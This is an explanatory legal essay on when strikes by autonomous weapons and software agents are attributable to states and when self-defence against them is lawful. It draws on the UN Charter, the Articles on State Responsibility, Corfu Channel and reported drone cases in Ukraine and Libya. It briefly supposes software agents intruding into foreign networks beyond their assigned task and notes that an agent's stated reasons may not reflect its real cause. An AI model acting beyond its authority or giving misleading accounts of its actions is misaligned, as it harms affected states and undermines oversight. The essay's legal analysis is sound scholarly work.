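# Attributing attacks by autonomous systems to states, and when self-defence against them is lawful

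## The law on force and state responsibility, and what autonomous systems change

International law limits when one state may use armed force against another, and separate rules determine when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. Lawyers drafted both sets of rules with human decisions in mind, such as a cabinet ordering an invasion or a pilot releasing a bomb. An *autonomous system* is a weapon or software agent that, once activated, selects and acts on targets without further human intervention. When one hits a foreign ship, town or network, there may have been no human decision at that moment to hit it. The government of the *struck state* still has to work out whether the strike counts as the act of the *deploying state* (the one that put the system into operation), how serious it is in law, and whether it may use force in reply. A legal adviser in a foreign or defence ministry usually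 does this work.

### The rules on force

The basic rules come from the Charter of the United Nations, a 1945 treaty to which nearly every state belongs. Article 2(4) bars members, in their international relations, from threatening or using force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter makes two exceptions. Article 42 lets the Security Council take military action when it considers that sanctions and other peaceful measures would not be enough. Under Article 51, a member that suffers an armed attack keeps its "inherent right" to defend itself, and its allies may help it, which the Charter calls "collective" self-defence. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council at once.

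Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the *use of force*, while Article 51 permits self-defence only against an *armed attack*. On the majority view, only the graver uses of force count as armed attacks, so a state can suffer an unlawful use of force without gaining the right to respond with force.

Lawyers call this body of rules the law on resorting to force, or *jus ad bellum*. It is separate from the law on conduct during war (*jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law), which governs whom the parties to a conflict may target, how much civilian harm an attack may cause and what precautions an attacker must take. A state can comply with one body of law while violating the other. For example, a government acting in lawful self-defence can still commit war crimes. Both bodies of law have a rule called "proportionality", but the rule for conduct during war compares the civilian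 harm an attacker expects with the military advantage, while the rule for self-defence compares the force a state uses with what its defence requires.

Most writing about military AI concerns conduct during war. Roscini (2026) notes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that legal scholars have paid little attention to AI in decisions to start using force. That has begun to change. International Law Studies' symposium *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026) includes Roscini's article, as well as work by Russell Buchan on intention and causation in the prohibition on force and by Katie Johnston on the armed-attack threshold.

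### When a state answers for what happened

Article 2(4) sets a prohibition but does not say when an event counts as a state's act. To decide that, advisers use the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, completed in 2001. Courts and governments widely treat them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 2 of this text (United Nations, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct "consisting of an action or omission" (a) is attributable to that state under international law and (b) breaches one of its international obligations.

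A state's conduct includes its omissions, so leaving a faulty system switched on can be as much the state's conduct as launching it. According to the Commission's commentary, there is no general rule that a wrong must cause damage, and whether it must depends on the obligation. Article 2 also does not mention intention, so whether a strike that nobody intended can breach the Charter depends on what Article 2(4) of the Charter requires, and lawyers disagree about that.

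Suppose a coastguard's autonomous patrol boat rams and sinks a neighbour's survey ship, and the coastguard's government replies that the software did it. That reply has no legal meaning until it is placed in the scheme. It could be a claim that the boat's movements were not the state's conduct (part a), or that the rule on force covers only deliberate acts (part b). Or the government could concede both parts and plead a recognised excuse, such as *force majeure*, for a breach that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made unavoidable. Each version needs different evidence and fails for different reasons. Treating "the machine chose" as a defence in its own right is probably the most common initial mistake.

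### The Charter applies whatever the weapon

None of these texts mentions software, but the International Court of Justice has found that the Charter's provisions on force "do not refer to specific weapons" and cover any use of force "regardless of the weapons employed". The finding is in paragraph 39 of its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which Roscini takes as a starting point. Advisory opinions from the Court, the UN's principal judicial body, do not bind states, but this passage has become the standard answer to the claim that no law governs new weapons.

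States have since given much the same answer about AI. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), or resolution 79/239, affirms that international law, including the Charter, applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of AI capabilities. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as the Assembly's first resolution on the topic. The resolution is not binding either, and the phrase "matters governed by it" leaves open what the law governs. Still, a government that voted for it would struggle to argue later that autonomous strikes fall outside the Charter.

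CCDCOE's *State responsibility*, an entry in the online cyber-law guide of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, also applies the same two-part test for responsibility to cyber operations.

Roscini worries that the existing rules presuppose human judgment, and that AI unsettles their assumptions about who acts and who is responsible. Whether that is a serious difficulty depends on how much humans are still involved.

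### What counts as autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when sensor readings such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature match a general "target profile", for instance that of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC (2026) has since pointed out that the user therefore cannot determine the exact target in advance. A 2023 US Department of Defense directive, quoted by Roscini, defines the term in almost the same way, as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

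This definition does not require AI. It covers landmines, the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they detect something to hit. Many "AI drones" fall outside it because their software only navigates, or locks on to a target a pilot has already picked, so a person still selects the target. Programs that only recommend targets fall outside it for the same reason.

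Governments have found it harder to agree on wording. In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted, by consensus, a characterisation of *lethal* autonomous weapons: one or more weapons and technological components "operating together", capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, without intervention by a person operating the system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari objects that this is looser than it looks. Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, which would have limited the term to parts the weapon needs to work. In a network where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and any of several launchers fires, the components that make up "the weapon" can change from one strike to the next. The word "capable"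 may even cover a sensor that has never contributed to an attack.

Little in the law on force depends on the label, since neither Charter article uses it. The Charter would apply to a system that blacks out a city's power grid without killing anyone, even though that system would fall outside the experts' wording. An adviser instead needs to know what people decided and when they last decided it. The answer differs across three situations.

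When a weapon picks its own target, people make their last decision at launch. They choose the place, the time and the kind of thing to hit, and the software matches what its sensors detect to that kind. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who wants a new treaty, argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that operators of such a drone select a category of target rather than a particular victim, and that once jamming cuts the radio link, only what they did before launch can count for liability.

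When a defensive system has standing authority to fire, the last positive human decision comes when a crew switches it to automatic and sets what it will treat as a threat, perhaps days before anything appears. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, uses a limited form of AI to analyse threats, support interception decisions and time its launches. An operator usually watches such systems and can cancel an engagement, so the final human contribution may be a decision to let the machine continue, or a failure to notice in time. This case is awkward because the state's machine may fire first, in the name of self-defence, before any person has judged that an attack was under way.

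Someone gives a software agent a goal, some tools and perhaps some limits, and the agent then works its way through other people's computers in foreign networks. Roscini quotes the legal scholar Samuli Haataja, who defines autonomy as a system's ability to pursue its goal in an environment "without direct or real-time human control". This definition fits software agents better than the weapons definitions do. A human may have made the last decision weeks before the damage occurs, and may never have named the affected network. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* list cyber operations alongside autonomous weapons among the military uses of AI. It makes sense for an adviser to consider the two together, because they raise the same Charter questions.

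In all three, people made choices that led to the strike. For this reason, the ICRC objects to talk of weapons making "decisions" and insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this is becoming a fiction. He is most persuasive about individuals, because a criminal court needs a person who intended a particular crime, and a commander whose system kills unforeseeably may well escape conviction. The state may still be responsible, because the test in Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility is conduct and breach, and an adviser can assess both without finding anyone to prosecute.

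How closely the outcome matches what people chose varies with the technology. Roscini distinguishes deterministic systems, which give the same output for the same input, from stochastic ones, which may not. Most machine learning involves some randomness. The less predictable a system is, the more likely an *unintended engagement*, an action that the people who built and deployed the system did not intend.

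### What is already in use

Until recently, autonomous weapons mostly operated within tight limits. The ICRC's 2025 paper found that militaries generally used them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians were present, and that an operator supervised almost every system. Mines were the exception. Two 2026 reports from the war in Ukraine describe much less confined use.

One reported case concerns Ukrainian forces. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relates a claim that surfaced on 10 June: around mid-2024, near the contested town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives the toll as at least two. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, and official Ukrainian policy prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception.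 The claim may well be true, but its only source so far is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who may not be impartial.

The evidence is better for the Russian case. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men in the city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way and exploded. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer, a model that sells for a few hundred dollars, and could read its stored terrain images and target-recognition code because it was not encrypted. *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation by the independent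 Russian outlet Meduza, adds that the drone had no antenna and flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

The case is weaker because the investigators work for one side in the war and the modules that the Times reporters photographed came from two other drones, though Nvidia did confirm what the modules were. But the missing antenna is hard to dismiss, and Russian practice elsewhere is consistent with the case. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by a Washington think tank, draws on Ukrainian analysis of another Russian model, the V2U, which also lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and selects its own targets. Ukraine has also been testing self-targeting systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, with no reported deaths.

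In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the software does not seem to have selected the three people who died. The crash was unintended but the attack on the gas station was intended, so an analysis needs to treat them separately.

Both incidents also took place during a war in which both states were already using force every day, so neither incident made a government ask whether it could now resort to force. They are evidence that the technology works well enough to kill. If the same drone had strayed into a neighbouring country at peace with Russia, the questions under the UN Charter would have arisen immediately.

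### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols each restrict a particular type of weapon. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so a few objectors can block a mandate. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

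The parties did agree that their expert group should spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating "an instrument", but they put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, regards the result as a veto for Russia and the United States. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward".

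Either way, an adviser faced with an incident today has no special treaty to consult, and this process is unlikely to produce one before late 2028. Even a strong protocol would have left Articles 2(4) and 51 and the rules on responsibility unchanged, because the Geneva dispute is over humanitarian law, the law on conduct during war.

### The adviser's questions

Take two neighbours at peace. One night a patrol drone belonging to one of them crosses the border, matches a radar station to its target profile and destroys it, killing four technicians. Nobody ordered this. The struck state's adviser should resist starting with the question the minister will ask, which is whether the air force may hit back. If it does, and it then emerges that a third country had taken control of the drone, the struck state may have used force unlawfully against a neighbour that did nothing. The safer order is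 this:

1. Whose system was it, and how did it come to strike? A malfunction, a careless target profile, enemy jamming and a deliberate order can all leave the same crater.
2. Does the system's conduct count as a state's? The answer is easier for a military drone than for one that a company or an armed group was running, or that someone had hijacked.
3. If nobody meant the strike to happen, was it still a use of force?
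4. Was it grave enough to be an armed attack?
5. If more drones seem to be coming, may the state act before they arrive? May it leave that reaction to a machine of its own, and what does it owe if the machine is mistaken?
6. Is force necessary at all, and if so, how much is proportionate?
7. If force is ruled out, what else may the state do to stop the strikes and obtain redress?

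## Establishing whose system it was and how it came to strike

In the radar-station case, four technicians are dead, and the adviser has a radar track and some wreckage. The neighbour's foreign ministry has telephoned to say that its drone malfunctioned, which may well be true. Before applying any legal rule, the adviser needs to know where the system came from, who was operating it, and whether a person chose the target. Ministers and newspapers tend to treat these three factual questions as one.

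An answer to one of these questions settles very little about the others. The United Nations (2021) Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored an arms embargo during the civil war there, recorded anti-aircraft missiles that Iran had made and Turkey had very probably supplied. An investigator who relied on the maker's name would have blamed the wrong government, and the panel warned against assuming that the country of manufacture was involved.

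*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for cyber operations. It asks which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and stresses that a finding on one point does not entail a finding on another. Its example is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It rates the technical evidence of Stuxnet's origin as strong, but no public record identifies the unit or commander who authorised its release.

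Whether a human chose the target may not affect whether the deploying state is responsible. But it matters a great deal to what happens next, because a deliberate strike suggests that more will follow, while a strike caused by a fault may be the only one.

### The evidence, and who holds it

The struck state usually has the wreckage, because it fell there. Investigators can trace parts and serial numbers to a factory and, if the manufacturer cooperates, to a buyer. Occasionally the hardware also shows that nobody was steering, as the missing antenna on the Zaporizhzhia drone did. Investigators could read that drone's targeting code too, but a more careful state would have encrypted it, and a warhead that detonates as designed destroys much of the other evidence.

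Radar tracks, satellite images and radio intercepts, most of them held by the attacked state and its allies, show roughly where a drone took off and how it flew. But an armed group or a third state's agents could have launched it from that area. If the drone flew straight to the target, that is equally consistent with a deliberate order and a badly specified target profile.

The launch data would settle more, but the deploying state holds it. The crew's records show which target profile they loaded, which software version was running, what time and area limits they set, and whether anyone was watching.

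A software agent leaves some traces on the victim's servers and others with foreign internet companies. Malik and colleagues treat NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through 65 countries in 2017, as proven to be Russian because it combined a known password-stealing routine, disk-wiping logic from earlier operations by the same Russian group, and infrastructure that overlapped with a 2016 intrusion. Combining markers in this way is reasonable, but some are stronger evidence than others. The password-stealing tool, Mimikatz, is free to download, so its presence alone proves almost nothing. An attacker can also avoid leaving markers by using only the legitimate tools already on the victim's machines, as the intruders did in the Volt Typhoon campaign against American infrastructure. The United States attributed that campaign to China, but Malik and colleagues call the public technical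 case weak.

Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), thinks establishing the facts is the hardest part of cyber attribution, since states work through proxies and disguise where an operation started. Haataja thinks the software's autonomy adds little to the legal difficulty.

The machine's logs are the best evidence of whether a person chose the target. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the software agent OpenClaw, offers a scheme for reading them. An investigator traces each action to its origin and classifies it as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. The same classification would work for a drone. If an operator orders a drone to attack radar stations in an area carelessly drawn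 across a border, and it strikes one on the far side, it has carried out its instruction, unlike a drone that left its assigned area.

But the scheme assumes that the investigator has the files, and the struck state normally does not. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) notes that without a trace of a software agent's decision path, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the agent was manipulated from outside or malfunctioned. Tamper-evident logging proves that nobody has changed the entries in a log, but *HANSARD* (2026), a paper on investigating AI agents, points out that it can never prove the log is complete. *HANSARD* also warns that an agent's stated reason for an action does not establish the cause and must itself be investigated.

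The deploying state may not be able to explain the strike either, even if it hands over all the information it has. Mayhem, a program that won a 2016 American contest for automated hacking and defence, often surprised its developers with its choices of which flaws to patch.

### What the International Court of Justice requires

Most disputes of this kind never reach the Court, because it can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Its approach to evidence still matters to advisers because it is the closest thing international law has to a common standard.

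The state that asserts a fact bears the burden of proving it. If the struck state sues over the radar station, it must prove that the drone was its neighbour's. If it bombs the drone's base and the neighbour sues, the struck state must prove that it had suffered an armed attack and that the neighbour was behind it. At least one claim of self-defence has failed for lack of proof. In Oil Platforms (2003), the Court found American evidence that Iran had laid a mine suggestive but inconclusive.

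The standard of proof is less certain. Neither the Court's Statute nor its Rules sets one, and the judges have worded it differently in different cases. In general, graver accusations seem to need stronger evidence. In Bosnia's case against Serbia (2007), the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, but for the charge of failing to prevent genocide it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

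The newest judgment, the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), suggests that the wording of the standard of proof may matter little compared with the evidence. The judgment, which found Myanmar responsible for genocide, has one paragraph on the burden of proof, one on the standard, and nearly fifty on how much weight particular kinds of evidence deserve. Four of those paragraphs concern Myanmar's failure to cooperate. EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) compares the judgment with the Court's older genocide cases and describes explicit efforts to change its approach, so the law may still be changing.

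When a machine carries out a strike, the difficulty of proving an accusation therefore depends on how it is worded. Accusing a state of ordering an attack on a radar station is a much graver charge, and so harder to prove, than saying that its drone destroyed the station and that it has not explained why.

### Corfu Channel

The Court's first case remains a close parallel to a strike by a machine that nobody is controlling. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same stretch, and experts identified them as a German contact type, which fires when a hull touches it. Whoever decided to mine the channel had not chosen *Saumarez* as a target.

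Britain never dropped its claim that Albania had laid the mines, but it produced hardly any evidence, and Albania had no navy. Its main case was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A witness, Lieutenant-Commander Kovacic, testified to seeing mines loaded onto two minesweepers in the Yugoslav port of Sibenik shortly before the explosions. The International Court of Justice (1949) sent two naval experts to Sibenik to check his account, but remained unconvinced. It held that so grave a charge against a state needed a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached, and it did not identify who laid the mines.

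Britain won on its fallback argument that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The judges refused either to presume that a state knows everything that happens in its waters or to shift the burden of proof on to Albania. But they recognised that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from getting direct evidence. The victim may therefore rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

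Albania's behaviour and the geography of the channel met that test. Albania had watched the channel so closely that a coastal battery fired on British cruisers in May 1946. Yet when the minefield was found in November, Albania protested against the British minesweeping but not against the mines, and it opened no inquiry, although Greece did so at once. The nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the shore, and the laying would have taken at least two hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, the Court's experts ran a small blacked-out motor ship through the area, and observers at an Albanian lookout post saw and heard it. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

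Because Albania knew about the minefield, it should have told shipping and warned the British squadron, which Albanian lookouts had reported almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court based this partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania did nothing, and that omission made it responsible.

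Britain won even though it could not prove who had attacked its ships, because it also had a smaller claim that it could prove. Similarly, in the radar-station case, a claim that the neighbour knew its drones were straying and failed to ground them may succeed even if a claim of deliberate attack would fail.

The parallel is weaker for software defects. The experts could stand on a hill and check what an Albanian lookout would have seen, but a software defect cannot be observed that way. The struck state would need other evidence of what its neighbour knew, such as earlier border incidents, complaints from other users of the same drone, or a manufacturer's warning that the neighbour had received.

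The case also limits how a state may gather evidence. Britain swept the mines in Albanian waters without Albania's consent and defended the operation as a way of securing proof, but the Court held that it violated Albania's sovereignty. Likewise, the radar station's owner has no right to send a team across the border to seize the drone's control equipment, even if its contents would be useful evidence.

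### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In its 2021 report, the Libya panel described how forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back General Khalifa Haftar's troops in 2020. Drones hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. According to the panel, these were remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. The panel added that crews had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without a data link to an operator.

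Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) shows how the passage reached the public. The article acknowledged that nobody could tell whether the attack had killed any soldiers.

Because of the "or", the sentence would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had done all the killing. The phrase about programming describes what the munition was set up to do, and the panel gave no date, place or casualty for any attack in which it had done so. The panel's annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic. For the whole passage on how the fighting changed, the panel listed confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, policy papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the law-of-war centre at West Point, accordingly treats the use as "possible" and notes that the panel did not say for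 certain that such systems had killed anyone. STM denied that its drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, though as the manufacturer it had an interest in saying so.

The panel used a gap in the cargo ship *Bana*'s tracking signal, a fuel receipt from the port, the testimony of three crew members and photographs of howitzers on board to show that the ship had carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli in January 2020. It also named Turkey as responsible for transferring the Kargu-2. It did not say whether Libyan fighters or Turkish personnel had launched the munitions, and it had no comparable evidence on whether software had chosen the targets.

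This is roughly what one should expect, because shipping weapons across the Mediterranean leaves evidence with other people, while switching a drone from manual to autonomous mode may leave no trace outside the drone and its control station. The wreckage can look the same either way. The panel had also asked Turkey about its arms deliveries and received no answer or no useful detail.

### Deciding before the proof is in

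A government with drones overhead has minutes or hours to act, as Poland had when Russian drones crossed its border in September 2025, but legal proceedings can take years. The Corfu Channel judgment came two and a half years after the explosion. The Gambia's case took seven years, and the judges then split nine to six, as Amos reports in *The Court Finally Said the Word* (2026). The American indictment that Malik and colleagues rely on for NotPetya came three years after the attack.

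Different responses need different amounts of proof, which makes the mismatch less severe than it looks. A state can shoot down an armed drone over its own territory without knowing who sent it, but it needs good evidence of where the drone came from and who operated it before bombing a launch site in another country. Self-defence also does not have to be instantaneous, so a state will not normally lose the right by spending a few days examining wreckage.

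No rule sets how certain a government must be when it acts outside a courtroom. It first decides for itself, at the risk that others will later judge the evidence inadequate. It would make sense to follow the Court in requiring more certainty as the stakes rise, so that a strike on a neighbour's air base requires much firmer proof than a diplomatic protest. If the neighbour insists that the attack was a malfunction, the quickest way to get firmer proof is to ask for the records.

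### Whether the deploying state must open its records

The case for a duty to disclose starts from Corfu Channel, where the Court accepted that a state may have to explain an unlawful act in its territory and cannot simply plead ignorance. The state may also, "up to a certain point", have to give details of its inquiries. A state controls its drone's logs at least as completely as Albania controlled its coast, and it chose to build the drone. Fairness also supports the duty, because a government that blames an attack on a malfunction is the only one able to show that the malfunction happened, so it should have to do so.

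The objections are serious. Corfu Channel concerned territory, and even there the Court did not shift the burden of proof. Logs and target profiles also reveal what a weapon looks for and what it misses, which would help an enemy. In the same case, Britain cited secrecy when it refused to produce naval orders the Court had requested, and the judges drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. A malicious state could also remove damaging entries from a log before handing it over.

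Under current law, the struck state can demand an explanation and draw cautious inferences if none comes, but it cannot treat silence as proof of a deliberate attack. A general duty to disclose the files would be a new rule, and probably a good one if neutral experts examined the evidence, as the Court's experts did at Sibenik and Saranda. Until states accept such a duty, the adviser should ask specific questions: whether the control link was working, what the last human command was, which software version was running, and what area the crew had set. The neighbour can answer these without revealing its target profiles. The adviser should also ask the neighbour to ground every drone of the same type, because the struck state can check compliance on its own radar.

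## Attributing a system deployed by the state's own forces

Once the evidence shows that the neighbour's own forces were operating the drone, most writers consider attribution easy. A state can act only through people, so the Articles on State Responsibility set out whose conduct counts as the state's. Under Article 4, this includes the conduct of the state's organs, whatever their function or rank. An organ includes "any person or entity" with that status under domestic law. The rule covers a private on sentry duty as well as the defence minister. A government cannot exempt an agency by giving it separate legal personality.

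Under Article 7 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the conduct of a state organ remains the state's "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", as long as it was acting as an organ at the time. Samuli Haataja's chapter on cyber attribution in Liivoja and Väljataga's book illustrates the rule with the Caire case of 1929. Members of Mexico's armed forces tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. When that failed, they took him to their barracks and later killed him. Their conduct counted as Mexico's, even if it went against their orders, because they wore uniforms and used army premises.

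The rule does not cover purely private conduct. That limit may not apply during an armed conflict, because a treaty on humanitarian law makes each party responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, and some commentators read "all" literally. If an ally lends a state an air-defence crew that then exercises the host state's governmental authority, Article 6 of the United Nations text attributes the crew's conduct to the host state.

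Attribution does not seem to depend on what equipment the organ used. Magdalena Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, therefore argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, reach the same conclusion for software, writing that Article 4 applies when a state's own organ fields the system, "irrespective of what executed the individual action".

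A few scholars disagree. Pacholska cites a 2016 article by J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel as one example of the view that a state is responsible for fully autonomous machines only if it has direct and effective control over them. But effective control is the test for private groups that a state supports, under Article 8 of the same text. Malik and colleagues point out that applying it to a state's own military makes the struck state's case needlessly harder. An army is an organ of the state, so the struck state does not have to prove that the government controlled it during the attack.

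### What exactly the state did

A weak point in this reasoning is that both articles are about persons and entities. The Commission's commentary, which Haataja quotes, gives "person or entity" a broad sense, but its examples are office holders, departments, commissions and similar bodies. Bérénice Boutin concludes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022) that the Articles envisage only the conduct of human beings, alone or in groups. She is probably right on the current text, in which case the adviser has to say which human conduct the struck state is complaining about.

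Suppose an officer in a border force activates an armed patrol drone. The officer marks out a patrol strip on the force's own side of the border, loads a target profile for vehicles carrying heavy guns, and leaves the drone to fly from an automatic charging station. Six weeks later, the drone fires across the border at a neighbouring state's post, where guards have just mounted a floodlight on a truck, and kills two of them. Nobody was watching the video feed, and the officer has since moved to another unit.

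Pacholska argues that under existing law the state's act is the human decision to deploy the system. Her example is a military base near a front line, with a gun system that guards against people as well as missiles. Villagers fleeing an attack approach in the dark, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore the warnings. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska thinks this may breach no rule of humanitarian law, because the mistake was honest and reasonable. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval. In her view, the commander was wrong to use such a system because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. The commander is an organ of the state, so the state is responsible. Her argument requires no proof of culpability or that the commander's physical act caused the deaths.

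She therefore says that AI adds nothing new. In her first version, it makes no legal difference whether the bad information came from software or a sentry. If the state escapes responsibility there, it is because humanitarian law is unclear about mistakes, as it was before weapons used AI.

Her argument works less well at the border post. Humanitarian law requires attackers to verify their targets, so a careless deployment can be a breach in itself. Article 2(4) of the Charter contains no such duty, and a state may fly armed patrols on its own side of a border, so the officer broke no rule on force on 1 March. By contrast, in Nicaragua's case against the United States (1986), the International Court of Justice treated the laying of mines in Nicaraguan waters as an unlawful use of force. Laying the mines was already an intrusion, so the Court could condemn it without examining each explosion.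 Activating the patrol drone becomes a wrong against the neighbour only when combined with the events of 12 April.

Paola Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, avoids this difficulty by attributing the whole attack to the state. She calls autonomous weapons "only 'tools'" of the user, though people sometimes describe her as saying that the machine's action is itself an act of state. Soldiers direct and launch an attack, whatever weapon they choose. If a conventional missile fails and hits a village, nobody disputes that the soldiers carried out the attack, and Gaeta sees no reason to dispute it when software picked the village. In her view, unintended engagements during the attack are attributable to the state that launched it, whatever caused them.

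But Gaeta is writing about war, where somebody has ordered an attack, and the border officer only sent out a patrol. Her argument can probably cover the patrol too, because her test of attribution is whether people were acting to perform a function of the state. Guarding a border is such a function, and the officer had armed the drone so that it could fire. Her argument fits less well if a ministry sets a software agent to maintain the ministry's own network and the agent then breaks into a foreign one. Deploying the agent is still conduct of the state, but the officials launched nothing that anyone would call an attack.

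The remaining approach is to treat the machine as if it were an agent or organ of the state, so that its actions count as the state's. Pacholska proposes this only for future systems that could change their own rules of operation beyond a framework set in advance, and she acknowledges that it would be new law. Her reason is fairness to commanders. If the state's responsibility depends on a commander's wrongful decision, holding the state responsible exposes the commander to discipline or prosecution, which seems harsh when the weapon had passed its legal review and failed in conditions like those of its tests. She cites the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion on injuries to UN staff, in which the court defined an agent "in the most liberal sense" as any person through whom the organisation acts, though she admits that the judges had humans in mind.

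### What the choice changes

| Account | Act the adviser judges | When the breach occurs | Whether care in deployment matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to deploy (Pacholska, existing law) | The officer's choices on 1 March, plus any later failure to recall the drone | Unclear: the conduct is on 1 March, the harm on 12 April | Probably, since a careful decision is hard to call wrongful |
| The whole attack (Gaeta) | The border force's armed operation, including the shots | 12 April | Not for attribution |
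| Machine as agent (Pacholska, proposal) | The drone's firing | 12 April | Not for attribution |

The date of a state's act matters because a state breaches only the obligations that bind it when it acts. Suppose the two governments had agreed to ban armed drones within five kilometres of the border, and the ban took effect on 1 April. If the state's act was the activation on 1 March, it came before the ban, and the neighbour would have to base its claim on the state's failure to ground the drone after the ban took effect. It could do so, since omissions count as conduct, but it would need different evidence. If the act was the shooting, it came after the ban took effect, and the neighbour could rely on it directly. The date makes no difference under the Charter's ban on force, which bound both states throughout.

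The state's care in deploying the system matters more if the act being judged is the decision to deploy than if it is the attack. A government in this position will usually say that it did everything right, that no reasonable engineer would have predicted the drone's confusion over the floodlight, and that the incident was a tragedy. If only the decision to deploy can be judged, this reply may be enough to show that the state committed no wrongful act against its neighbour. If the act is the attack, the state has still shot two border guards, and its care is relevant only if the rule on force requires some fault, which is a question of breach rather than attribution.

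The struck state should therefore base its claim on the attack and keep careless deployment as a fallback, much as Britain kept Albania's knowledge of the minefield in reserve. It should also avoid citing Article 7 merely because the drone did something nobody wanted. On Haataja's analysis, that article depends on whether the official exceeded their authority, regardless of how the software behaved. Article 7 would apply if the officer had loaded a target profile that headquarters had forbidden. If the drone simply misread a floodlight, no official exceeded their authority, and Article 4 is enough to attribute the attack.

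### How the analysis carries over to software

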